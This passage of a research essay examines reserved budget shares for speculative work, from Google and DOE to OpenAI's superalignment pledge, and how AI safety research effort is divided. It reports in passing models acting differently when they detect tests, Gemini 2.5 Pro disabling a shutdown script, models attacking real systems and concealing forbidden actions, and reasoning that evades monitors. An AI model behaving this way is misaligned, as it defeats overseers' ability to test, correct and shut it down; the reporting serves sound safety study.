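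The measure can also overstate how much a company reallocates. The researchers treated the lowest share of capital spending that each business unit received in any year as stuck, and the rest as money that could move. A unit that builds a factory every few years and spends little in between has a very low minimum, so its company can look like an active reallocator even if it follows the same building schedule for 15 years.

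Over periods of less than three years, companies that reallocated more capital had lower returns than those that reallocated less. Investors may have been wary of big changes at first, or the new investments may have needed time to pay off. Hall and colleagues advise reallocating steadily over the medium to long term rather than making dramatic changes every year.

Critics of such flexibility object that it does not give new ventures enough time and commitment. McKinsey's *How nimble resource allocation can double your company's value* replies that a company can avoid this by agreeing in advance on how to measure whether an investment is paying off. That is reasonable for a business with customers, but much weaker for a speculative agenda, which by definition gives little early feedback. A measure that shows progress on such an agenda after six months may be tracking the wrong thing.

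The study tracks how much capital moves between business units. That doesn't test a reserved share, because a company can move a lot of capital while keeping the same split between core and speculative work. A company that sets aside 10 percent for new ventures can still be among the most active reallocators if it moves enough of the other 90 percent. Hall and colleagues describe one natural-resources company that used a reserve to move money faster. It let its chief executive allocate 5 percent of its capital alone, outside the yearly budget process, so that he could fund promising growth without first taking money from a colleague.

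Active and inactive companies differed little in how often they started new businesses or sold old ones, but their activity in building up or cutting back existing businesses differed by 170 percent. This complicates the argument for reserving a share at all. Hall and colleagues write that people rarely resist giving money to new opportunities. This seems to contradict the executive whose small projects left nothing for the larger ones, but both may be right. People may accept a small pilot because it costs little and threatens nobody, then resist when it needs ten times as much money and somebody else has to give it up. If so, a reserved share that pays only for pilots protects speculative work when it needs the least protection.

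### Google's 20 percent time

Google's engineers enforced 20 percent time themselves, and the company never published how many hours they spent on it. Marissa Mayer, then a vice president at Google, gave the most specific account of its results in a talk at Stanford in May 2006 (Mayer, 2006, *License to Pursue Dreams*). People had asked her whether the policy meant giving away a fifth of the company's productivity, so she went through Google's product launches from the last six months of 2005 and found that half had come out of 20 percent time. She concluded that this time produced two and a half times the output one would expect.

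The calculation counts launches, so a small feature counts as much as a major product. Much of the other 80 percent of the work maintained and improved existing products without launching anything, so it would look unproductive however valuable it was. An engineer may also have started a product in 20 percent time and then had a full team to finish it. Schmidt and Rosenberg's remark about "120 percent time" suggests that the input was more than a fifth of normal hours.

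Mayer herself put little weight on the number. She said that hardly anyone kept every Friday free, and that people would instead work on their main project for a few months and then spend a few weeks on their own project, or use their evenings. She thought the policy mattered because of the trust it expressed. This looseness probably made the policy more useful, but it also meant that nobody could have shown that Google was breaking it.

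Larry Page began closing projects in 2011, just after he returned as Google's chief executive. Hall and colleagues cite this as an example of good pruning. The 20 percent rule had led to AdSense and Gmail, but also to many peripheral projects that needed maintenance. A reserve that lets people start projects without asking will produce more than the company can support, so the company also needs a policy for ending them.

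### Reserves set by governments

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have a much more formal reserve, called laboratory-directed research and development. Most of their money comes with assigned work, but this program lets each laboratory's director spend a small percentage of the budget on ideas from the laboratory's own scientists, subject to the department's oversight. The proposals compete with one another rather than with the assigned work. Because the laboratories fund the reserve through an overhead charge on their other work, it rises and falls with the budget, and nobody has to argue for it again each year.

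Congress limits the percentage by law and has changed the limit several times. It reduced the maximum from 6 percent to 4 percent for the 2000 fiscal year and restored it to 6 percent a year later. It then allowed 8 percent for some years before returning to 6. It later set a minimum of 5 percent and a maximum of 7 percent for the three nuclear weapons laboratories. These laboratories credit the program with many of their patents and with attracting young scientists. That may well be true, but the laboratories also want to keep the money, and nobody knows what the same scientists would have produced with ordinary funding.

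The program has probably lasted so long largely because it is small and each laboratory has a named person in charge of it. The reduction in 2000 shows that a legal rule is secure only while enough of the people who can change the law support it.

A proposal for a wider reserve got less far. In 2005, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a report by a committee of the US National Academies, recommended that federal research agencies set aside at least 8 percent of their budgets for high-risk, high-payoff research. Program managers would choose the projects at their own discretion, to get around the caution of ordinary reviews. Congress never made the 8 percent binding.

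### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

Some published percentages describe what an organization is doing without committing it to continue. Demis Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast at the end of 2025 that "effectively" half of the company's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected to need both to reach AGI. He named no unit and no one who would keep the balance, and he would not have broken a promise if the split were 60-40 the next year.

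In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years. The pledge separated safety from other work, not core from speculative work, since the team could use the computing power for any approach. But it is a good test of whether a company will keep a reserve when its main business could use the same resource.

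The wording might have meant 20 percent of the existing chips in each of the four years, or a total that the team could use up gradually. Either way, the baseline was what OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If its computing power tripled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be about 7 percent of the total after one year, 2 percent after two, and less than 1 percent after three. Many people still remember the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

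OpenAI's leaders, who also had products to run and new models to train, decided how much computing power the team got. In May 2024 Leike resigned and wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Jeremy Kahn later reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received close to the promised 20 percent. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

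Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter. The pledge covered four years, so most of the computing power may have been planned for later, but the team that was supposed to receive it no longer existed. OpenAI said it would integrate the work into its other research, after which outsiders cannot tell what counts toward the 20 percent.

The Energy Department's reserve was backed by a law, a yearly baseline and an official outside the laboratory who could object, while OpenAI's had none of these. The team's leaders could complain or resign, and they eventually did both.

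### Relabeling

A group of 50 with a 10 percent minimum needs five people on speculative agendas. If it has only two, it can meet the minimum on paper by relabeling three people who already build tests as a "foundations of evaluation" team.

The usual safeguard is to write down what counts before the money is available and to have someone outside the group check the classification. Schmidt's separate rooms at Google were a crude version of this for executives, since anyone could see where they were. The definition should rest on what people can know at the start, such as whether the method is new to the organization and whether anyone has a way to measure early progress, rather than on a forecast of how radical the result will be. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unleash the Unexpected for Radical Innovation* describes seven projects at the chemical company DuPont that were expected to fail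 because of low returns. Three clearly succeeded, including Tyvek, a tough synthetic sheet now used in protective clothing. DuPont stopped two, and two were still in development.

Work can also drift back toward the familiar without anyone cheating. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that researchers with larger grants tended to expand their ongoing projects, while those with smaller ones were more likely to try new directions. Earlier studies found the opposite for companies, which explored more when they had extra cash. One possible reason is that a new project needs things money cannot quickly buy, such as the right postdoctoral researcher. If so, doubling a team's speculative budget may mostly expand its existing agendas, and several small grants that require new work would do more to start others.

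### Raiding

Managers are most tempted to take from a reserved share when the rest of the organization is short of money, people or chips. Doing so rarely causes visible harm that year, because speculative work seldom has deadlines.

The harm is easier to see in Chao and Kavadias's model, where taking the money after two years has much the same effect as a disruption. With the earlier numbers, an organization that is more than about 70 percent likely to stop its speculative program after two years should do only core work from the start. An unreliable reserve can therefore be worse than none. Researchers who join the program have also given up other work because they were promised that the reserve would last.

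One safeguard is to take the decision away from those who would benefit from the money. The natural-resources company did this by giving the decision to its chief executive, which works only as long as the chief executive does not want the money for something else. Computing power at an AI company is harder to protect because its leaders are themselves under pressure to release the next model. The company could require a board or an outside funder to approve any cut, and could publish each quarter how much the reserved team requested and received. Publishing these figures would not force the company to keep its promise, but people would find out within months if it broke it.

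An organization can also commit to projects rather than to the percentage. Suppose it devotes 10 percent of its effort to speculative five-year projects and starts a fifth of them each year. About 2 percent of its total effort then becomes available each year as projects finish. If it decides to end speculative work, it can do so in five years without stopping any project halfway. If it needs the people sooner because the deadline has moved closer, it will have to break some commitments, and it should say in advance what would justify that.

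### Spending to fill the quota

If good speculative proposals are scarce, a strict minimum forces an organization to fund bad ones. In the earlier example, it spends the reserve on a project worth 2 when a core project would have been worth 3. It may then keep funding the weak project because closing it would leave the quota unfilled.

The obvious safeguard is to let the people in charge of the reserve leave money unspent, as the manager in *Robust Capital Budgeting* does. But if unspent money returns to core work, everyone in core work has an interest in finding this year's speculative proposals disappointing, and the rules let core work raid the reserve. It is safer to carry the money over to the next year for speculative work, with a limit on how much can build up. Staff time can't be saved, so the equivalent is to lend staff to core work until a fixed date.

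Ending projects needs a separate rule. Hall and colleagues report that when Lee Raymond ran Exxon Mobil, he had planners pick 3 to 5 percent of the company's assets for possible sale every year, and that a division could keep one of those assets only if it had a convincing plan to turn it around. A research group could likewise choose one or two speculative agendas each year, ask their researchers what they have learned and what would make them give up, and move the money to another speculative agenda if the answers are poor. Because the money would stay in the reserve, reviewers would have no reason to close an agenda to fund core work. Researchers will be more candid if a closed agenda does not count against them, for the reason Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias give.

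### Keeping a share after its reason has gone

A reserved share that is protected from every cut may outlast its usefulness. Intel began as a maker of memory chips and later earned most of its money from processors. By the time its senior managers decided to leave the memory business, it brought in only 4 percent of sales but still took a third of all research spending, according to Innosight. Lower-level managers had already moved away from memory in practice. No rule had reserved that third for memory, and a formal percentage would have been even harder to remove.

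The simplest protection is to give the share an expiry date. The organization writes down why it chose the share and what it expected to learn, then sets it again from scratch after a fixed number of years. The executives in the business game chose better when they had not seen last year's budget, so the people setting the new share should make their own estimates before learning the old one.

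## How do AI safety organizations divide their effort now?

Speculative research makes up about 4 or 19 percent of technical AI safety work by a rough count of researchers, depending on which lines of research are classed as speculative. An organization that reserves a share of its effort for speculative work must also decide which lines qualify before it can tell whether it is meeting that share.

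### Three ways to sort the same research

People may call safety research speculative because it will take a long time to become useful, will probably fail, or departs from an organization's usual methods. How speculative interpretability (the study of how models work internally) is depends heavily on which of these criteria is used.

The most ambitious interpretability researchers want to reverse-engineer a whole model. They would break it into parts, work out what each part computes, and check the explanation by changing parts and seeing whether the model behaves as predicted. If they succeeded, they could predict what the model would do in untested situations, and perhaps tell whether it was hiding a goal.

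Other interpretability work is much more modest. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior in 2025, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model was running. This partly stopped the model from noticing the tests, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) presents this as a model of useful work, partly because the researchers did it with very little understanding of Sonnet's internal workings.

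Sparse autoencoders fall somewhere in between. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people could recognize.

| Work | Time to use | Chance of success | Distance from the team's usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering a whole model | Many years | Low or unknown | None, for a team that has always done it |
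| Sparse autoencoders in early 2024 | Unclear | Unknown, with no good early test | Small |
| Stopping Sonnet 4.5 from noticing tests | Immediate | Uncertain, but a quick experiment could settle it | Small, though the problem was new |

Under the third test, complete reverse-engineering counted as core work for a team that had worked on it for years. Such a team could have followed 70-20-10 and still spent 70 percent of its time on the research least likely to succeed.

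The tests also give conflicting results outside interpretability. AI control researchers assume that a model is actively trying to get around its safety measures, and they design ways to get useful work from it anyway. This assumption is very pessimistic, but many of their methods involve monitoring that companies can try on today's models. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI want AI systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification. Programmers have used formal verification for decades, but nobody knows whether it can cover a powerful AI system acting in the real world.

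The best tests of whether an agenda is speculative are its chance of success and how early anyone can tell if it is working, because these lead people to undervalue an agenda when it competes with core work. An organization should record lead time separately, since it determines how much a deadline reduces the value of the work. Distance from current methods mostly affects whom the organization has to hire.

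It should also classify agendas or projects rather than whole fields, because "twenty percent for interpretability" could fund either a monitoring tool that a company will use next month or a theory that may never work.

### A count of the field in 2025

The most detailed public count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 30, 2025. It sorts the field into about 70 agendas and estimates how many full-time-equivalent staff work on most of them, usually as a range such as 10 to 50. The table adds up these ranges and counts open-ended estimates, such as "100+", at their minimum.

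| Group of agendas | FTEs | Speculative? |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models' outputs through further training) | 500+ | No |
| Other work on models' behavior and training data | 311–915 | No |
| Evaluations of current models, including attacks on them | 361–690 | No |
| Interpretability with nearer-term uses | 200–500 | No |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 20–80 | No |
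| Ambitious interpretability | 184–434 | Broad definition only |
| Alignment of many AIs, or of AI with institutions | 40–65 | Broad definition only |
| Safety by construction | 12–115 | Yes |
| Theory | 14–73 | Yes |
| Total | 1,642–3,372 | |

The narrow definition covers theory and safety by construction. Theory includes mathematical work on whether an AI will accept correction and on how it forms concepts. Safety by construction includes guaranteed-safe AI and Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals. Both depend on methods that nobody has yet shown to work on frontier models.

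The broad definition adds research that has produced more results but whose main benefit is still far off. Dividing interpretability into two groups is a judgment that Arb did not make. The ambitious group consists of reverse-engineering, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, the geometry of models' internal representations, how structure develops during training, and comparisons with human learning.

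If every agenda is at the midpoint of its range, the speculative share is about 4 percent under the narrow definition and 19 percent under the broad one. The shares fall to about 1 and 9 percent if the speculative agendas are at the bottom of their ranges and everything else is at the top, and rise to about 10 and 33 percent in the opposite case. The midpoint share is therefore less than half of Google's 10 percent under the narrow definition and nearly twice it under the broad one, so people who disagree about whether the field is above or below 10 percent may simply be using different definitions.

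The shares also depend on whether the total includes iterative alignment. Arb estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on it, but qualifies this with "in some sense" because the company teams that do it also make models more useful to customers. Without iterative alignment, the midpoint shares are 5 and 23 percent.

These figures are rough. Arb's reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the field, spent only about two hours on each entry, and used only public information. They include early and hard-to-explain work where they can, but admit that they mostly capture problems on which people can already write papers. This probably makes the speculative share look too small. There is no estimate for agent foundations, the attempt to define agents and goals mathematically. If 20 people work on it, the narrow share rises to 5 percent.

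Double counting is another problem. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, appears under five interpretability agendas. Two of those, "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, have the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs and the same list of names. A reader from AE Studio also found that the entry on the company's research listed three papers under titles that did not exist, although the links went to real work. Arb has since corrected the titles.

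Theory and safety by construction account for 10 percent of publications (78 of the roughly 770 papers and posts that Arb lists under its agendas), compared with 4 percent of the people. Many of the 78 are blog posts, which take less work than an experiment on a large model. A funder who judged staffing by publications would therefore overestimate the share of people doing speculative research by more than a factor of two.

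Most of the narrow share appears to be outside the AI companies. Arb lists no AI company among the funders of theory or safety by construction, though it lists no funder for several of these agendas. The groups are also small. Of the eight theory agendas with estimates, six have 1 to 10 FTEs, one has 5 to 10, and one has 3. Several may therefore be below the critical mass of about 6 that Kenna and Berche found in applied mathematics.

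A theory group of three people does only speculative work, so it has no effort to divide between core and speculative research. The field's 4 percent share for speculative work is therefore mostly an average of small groups that do nothing else and much larger ones that do almost none. It is little evidence of how an organization that does both kinds of work has chosen to divide its effort.

### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

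The field's broad share has probably fallen since Arb's count. On December 1, 2025, the day after the review period ended, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts with a problem that matters for making AGI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. It then looks for a "proxy task", a related problem with measurable results on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

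One reason was that models had become more interesting to study. They now showed safety-relevant behavior that earlier models didn't, such as evaluation awareness, so researchers could experiment on problems they could previously only imagine. The other reason was disappointment with reverse-engineering, both the team's own and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still made significant errors in reproducing models' internal activity, and those errors showed no sign of going away. Models also increasingly used tools and long chains of reasoning, which made their computations harder to trace. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

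The team changed its mind in large part because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent most of 2024 on them and at first measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity using few features. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the method to be useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

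The researchers learned more once they tried to use the technique. They had predicted that a detector built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting new explanations, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Sometimes the team could explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down partway through a series of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems first. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed the shutdown.

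Google DeepMind's argument is about marginal return, like Brin's argument for moving engineers from search to e-mail. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says the work shouldn't stop, arguing only that the next researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It gave up most of its own work on sparse autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. Arb estimates that 150 to 300 FTEs work on reverse-engineering and sparse autoencoders and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability, which fits that view. If half of the first group had since moved to less speculative work, the field's speculative share, broadly defined, would have dropped from 19 to 14 percent.

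The argument depends only partly on forecasts of AGI. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful in two to five, in case AGI comes that soon. It says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes research progresses faster with feedback. Its evidence for this is mostly its own experience. The year on sparse autoencoders shows what can go wrong without feedback, but one team's bad year isn't enough to tell how often such research succeeds.

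The team still allows projects driven by curiosity, within limits. Researchers choose a setting where they are likely to find something useful, explore freely for a fixed time, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned. The team aims for two weeks of exploration and advises against extending a project more than once without such a task. This limit suits a new idea about an existing model, which researchers can test in days, but not an agenda that needs five years before anyone can judge it. A team that applied the limit to everything would have almost no speculative agendas, whatever percentage it had reserved for them.

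### Anthropic's interpretability team

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change in Anthropic's team. The team had historically concentrated on the long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it had moved substantially toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also taken up new ways of describing how models think, and this work included basic research on how models generalize from their training.

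This was largely because Anthropic now needed interpretability for problems it already had. Its models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team had recently put a lot of work into investigating why such things happened, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Another concern was that reading models' written reasoning might no longer catch problems. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the alternative is to inspect their internal activity. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the company needs to understand what its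 training changes.

The two teams moved in the same direction for somewhat different reasons. Google DeepMind's team had mainly become less optimistic about reverse-engineering, which lowers *b*, the weight of speculative work. Anthropic's team had found more valuable uses for nearer-term work, which raises *a*, the weight of core work. Either change lowers the best share for speculative work. Anthropic's change could reverse if other people took over the investigations or the incidents became rarer, while Google DeepMind's would reverse only if reverse-engineering started to produce better results.

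Anthropic's team had already been doing practical work as well as patient theory. Jack Lindsey's group there had stopped Sonnet 4.5 from noticing tests, in a project that began when someone wondered what would happen. On another project, researchers spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character was, without a clear goal, before they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent it. Google DeepMind's team thought the Anthropic researchers might have found nothing if they had started with a measurable task. It also thought the group's good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have, justified the freedom to explore without a clear goal.

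### The case for the longer program

The best-known defense of complete understanding is *Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher. Other replies to Google DeepMind's announcement objected more to how the company chose research than to its view of sparse autoencoders.

One critic argued that asking in advance how research will help steers people away from the most important discoveries. The critic wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The critic also thought that much of AI safety no longer tried to solve the central problem. In the critic's view, a principled theory would also let people know in advance whether it worked, instead of relying on luck.

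A defender of the team replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from "engineering-type work", a term the two of them used to include much of what academics would call science. The defender argued that monitoring models' reasoning, AI control and similar methods might each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would be enough. The two critics mainly disputed whether such methods reliably reduce risk at all. Someone who doubts that they do will give little weight to core work and may want most of the field to look for better theories.

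The examples of Newton and Darwin have the same weakness as Nagji and Tuff's figure of 70 percent for returns from transformational projects, because people who followed their curiosity for 20 years and found nothing are forgotten. The examples show that open-ended research can be enormously valuable, but not how often it is. They also support having some researchers do this work in the field more strongly than they support having them in any particular company.

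*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, argues that interpretability researchers put extra effort into studying a model's internals but are then judged against methods that don't require it. Because of this incentive, a team keeps only the work that beats the simpler methods, whether or not it has taught anyone anything. A team that intends to pursue both understanding and measurable results may therefore end up with only the results.

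This objection is serious because Google DeepMind's team explicitly wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks. The team accepts understanding itself as a task if researchers can test it. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. But a half-finished theory may be on the right track and still fail such a test, and the project would then end too early.

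*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* says that both camps are partly right. It says the pragmatic camp bases its work on models' actual behavior and is closer to solving specific problems, such as written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

### What AI companies disclose

The interpretability teams explained their choices in terms of the problems they wanted to solve and how soon they expected results. Figures for whole companies are rarer and usually cover safety work as a whole. Arb estimated in 2025 that safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at Anthropic, less than 3 percent at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2 percent at Meta and less than 1 percent at xAI. If Anthropic assigned a tenth of its safety staff to speculative agendas, those people would make up less than 0.5 percent of the company.

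In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power, one of the measures proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development done by AI itself used about 12 percent.

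The 6 percent is a share of research computing only, so safety's share of all of Anthropic's computing, including its services to customers, could be quite different. The figure also covers a single week, which may have been unusual. For example, one large training run would lower the percentage even if the safety teams had all the chips they wanted. The figure doesn't separate core from speculative safety work.

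This is still more than most companies reveal. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such measures. If the company regularly published the figure using a fixed definition, outsiders could see whether the share for safety was falling.

Anthropic's measurement records what happened in one week and does not commit the company to a fixed ratio of core to speculative research. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent did not set such a ratio either. A ratio would also be difficult to check because of how these companies organize their work. Most of Anthropic's safety teams, for example, are named after a problem or a method, such as Interpretability, Control and Model Welfare, and any of them could do both core and speculative work.

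OpenAI's leaders may not control the split very closely. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". That is closer to Google's 20 percent time, in which employees chose their own projects, than to 70-20-10, but with no fixed share of time.

### What funders and field leaders want more of

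Funders have more direct influence on small theoretical groups, because most of these groups have no product revenue. The UK AI Security Institute has its own researchers working on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work if it had enough data, training and computing power. It also supports the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and AI. The agenda's other supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and the British research agency ARIA. Coefficient Giving and ARIA also fund guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI.

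Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered $40 million in 2025 for technical safety research in 21 areas. The UK institute also runs a funding program, the Alignment Project. When a call for proposals lists a speculative area, researchers learn that they may apply, which matters if they have stopped proposing risky work because they expect reviewers to reject it. But unless the funder also sets money aside for that area, their proposals still have to compete with less speculative ones. Divided evenly, the $40 million would have given each area about $1.9 million, enough for several small theory groups but not for much research on the largest models.

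Respondents to the February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety also chose up to three of 14 areas that most deserved significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States.

Respondents also rated whether each type of risk should get more or less spending, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was +0.78 for the risk of people using AI to seize power and −0.14 for the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. The negative average came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned toward spending more on misaligned AI.

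The survey did not separate speculative from core work, so it doesn't show whether field leaders want less speculative research. Someone who wants a smaller share for technical research as a whole might still want more of that research to be speculative. The wording was also ambiguous, so some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others may have voted for more of nearly everything.

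The sample was also narrow, since the respondents were attending an invitation-only meeting and had agreed to share their answers. One critic said the organizers had selected people who largely agreed with one another, and that the organizers had promoted memos arguing for more attention to AI-enabled seizures of power. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organizer acknowledged a selection effect but thought the critic exaggerated the memos' influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

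In their memos for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. If so, a funder can set aside 10 percent of its budget for speculative agendas without adding any researchers to them. Measuring the share in FTEs would show this sooner than measuring it in dollars.

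## What share should a safety organization give to speculative agendas?

One of the main business reasons for giving core work a large share is that its profits can pay for experiments. This reason mostly doesn't apply to a safety organization, because a better test for deception brings in no revenue that could support a theory group. Core work may still help fund speculative work indirectly, since donors and executives like results they can understand.

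Nobody can count the catastrophes that safety research has prevented, so the organization has to estimate the value of speculative work largely from arguments. A company wants to make a breakthrough before its rivals do, but a method that keeps advanced AI under control benefits everyone and is worth the same whoever finds it. So the organization should consider what the whole field needs, then what its own people can best add.

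A low chance of success is not by itself a reason to give speculative agendas a smaller share. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) points out that a philanthropist who achieves nothing faces no equivalent of bankruptcy, and so can aim for the highest expected benefit. An organization whose donors would leave after a few failures has to be more careful.

### How hard alignment may prove

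The most obvious reason for a large speculative share is that alignment, making AI systems reliably do what people intend, may be very hard. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a lot of focused research can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can solve the problem, and research is best used to provide evidence for stopping AI development.

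Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expected research to make the most difference, but it published no percentages. It thought improving its existing training methods would achieve a lot in the easier of these scenarios. Its best hope for the harder ones was reverse-engineering models, which it called "a big, risky bet".

The table uses invented numbers to show how scenarios like these determine a share. Each gain is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, if the scenario is true.

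| How hard alignment is | Probability | Gain from doubling the field's core work | Gain from doubling its speculative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 30% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 15% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Impossible | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives core work a weight of 0.76 and speculative work 0.24. With logarithmic returns, the best speculative share for the field is therefore 24 percent.

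The easy scenario has half the probability but only a tenth of the total weight, because things would probably go well there anyway. The moderate scenario has two-thirds of the weight. An organization that divided its effort by probability alone would put half of it into problems that hardly need more work.

Greater pessimism can raise or lower the best share for speculative agendas. If 15 percentage points of probability move from "easy" to "hard", the best share rises to 35 percent. If the 15 points already on "hard" move to "impossible", the best share falls to 8 percent. Someone who thinks no research could succeed has almost as little reason to fund speculative agendas as someone who thinks alignment is easy.

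In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, gave probabilities for how hard alignment might be. He used a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, on which the problem might be as hard as inventing the steam engine, running the Apollo program, or settling P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. Hubinger thought that models at the time were pretty well aligned, but that this was little evidence of whether the problem was at the Apollo level, because people could still check what the models did and misaligned models hid their misalignment badly.

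Hubinger considered three ways in which a model could become dangerously misaligned. In early 2024, he estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance that learning to predict text would cause a catastrophic problem, and he later lowered this to 1 to 5 percent. His 2024 estimates for the other two were 10 to 15 percent for further training that accidentally brings out a malicious character, and 20 to 25 percent for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company for profit, which rewards a model for acquiring money and influence. At the time of the later estimate, training on long tasks still worried him most, and companies had done little of it.

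If the three routes were independent, the midpoints of their ranges would imply about a 34 percent chance that at least one proves catastrophic. Using that figure for the hard scenario, and taking the extra from the easy one, raises the best speculative share from 24 to 37 percent.

This uses Hubinger's numbers loosely, because they are chances that something goes wrong, while the share depends on the chance that speculative research would fix it. Also, much of the research he wants on the hard parts of alignment gives early feedback. He is especially keen on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Because they know what is wrong with such a model, they can measure whether a treatment works, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains. A team could therefore spend all its time on the hard parts of alignment and have few speculative agendas.

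### Separate budgets for rival outlooks

Some organizations would reasonably distrust any table like the one above. They could instead give each camp its own budget and let it choose projects by its own standards. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, does this with whole causes and calls it worldview diversification. Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving.

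In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published how it expected to recommend dividing its money. At least 50 percent would go to improving the long-term future, mostly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes, and about 10 percent to "straightforward charity", such as the health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. It also expected to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and at least $50 million on scientific research, partly to attract good staff and advisers. It had not yet decided how much to spend on farm animals.

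Its 10 percent did the reverse of Google's. It protected well-understood work from speculative work that might otherwise have taken all the money.

Open Philanthropy used separate budgets mainly because it had no agreed unit for comparing the causes, and the choice of unit can change which cause ranks higher even when the funder's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chicken matters 1 percent as much as a human, and otherwise that chickens don't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1 percent of a human on average, which is enough for cheap animal campaigns to rank above human charities. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, so the average is astronomical and human charities rank higher.

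Researchers on core and speculative safety agendas rarely have this problem. They mostly want to lower the chance of catastrophe and disagree about how, so they have a common unit for comparing agendas, even if they can't measure it well. They may also disagree about method, since some distrust any estimate that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge benefit. Open Philanthropy noted of its own causes that answering this doubt with another such estimate would assume the very thing in dispute. This is a reasonable argument for giving each approach some protected money, but it doesn't determine how much. Karnofsky called an even split between two worldviews "a blunt and unprincipled approach".

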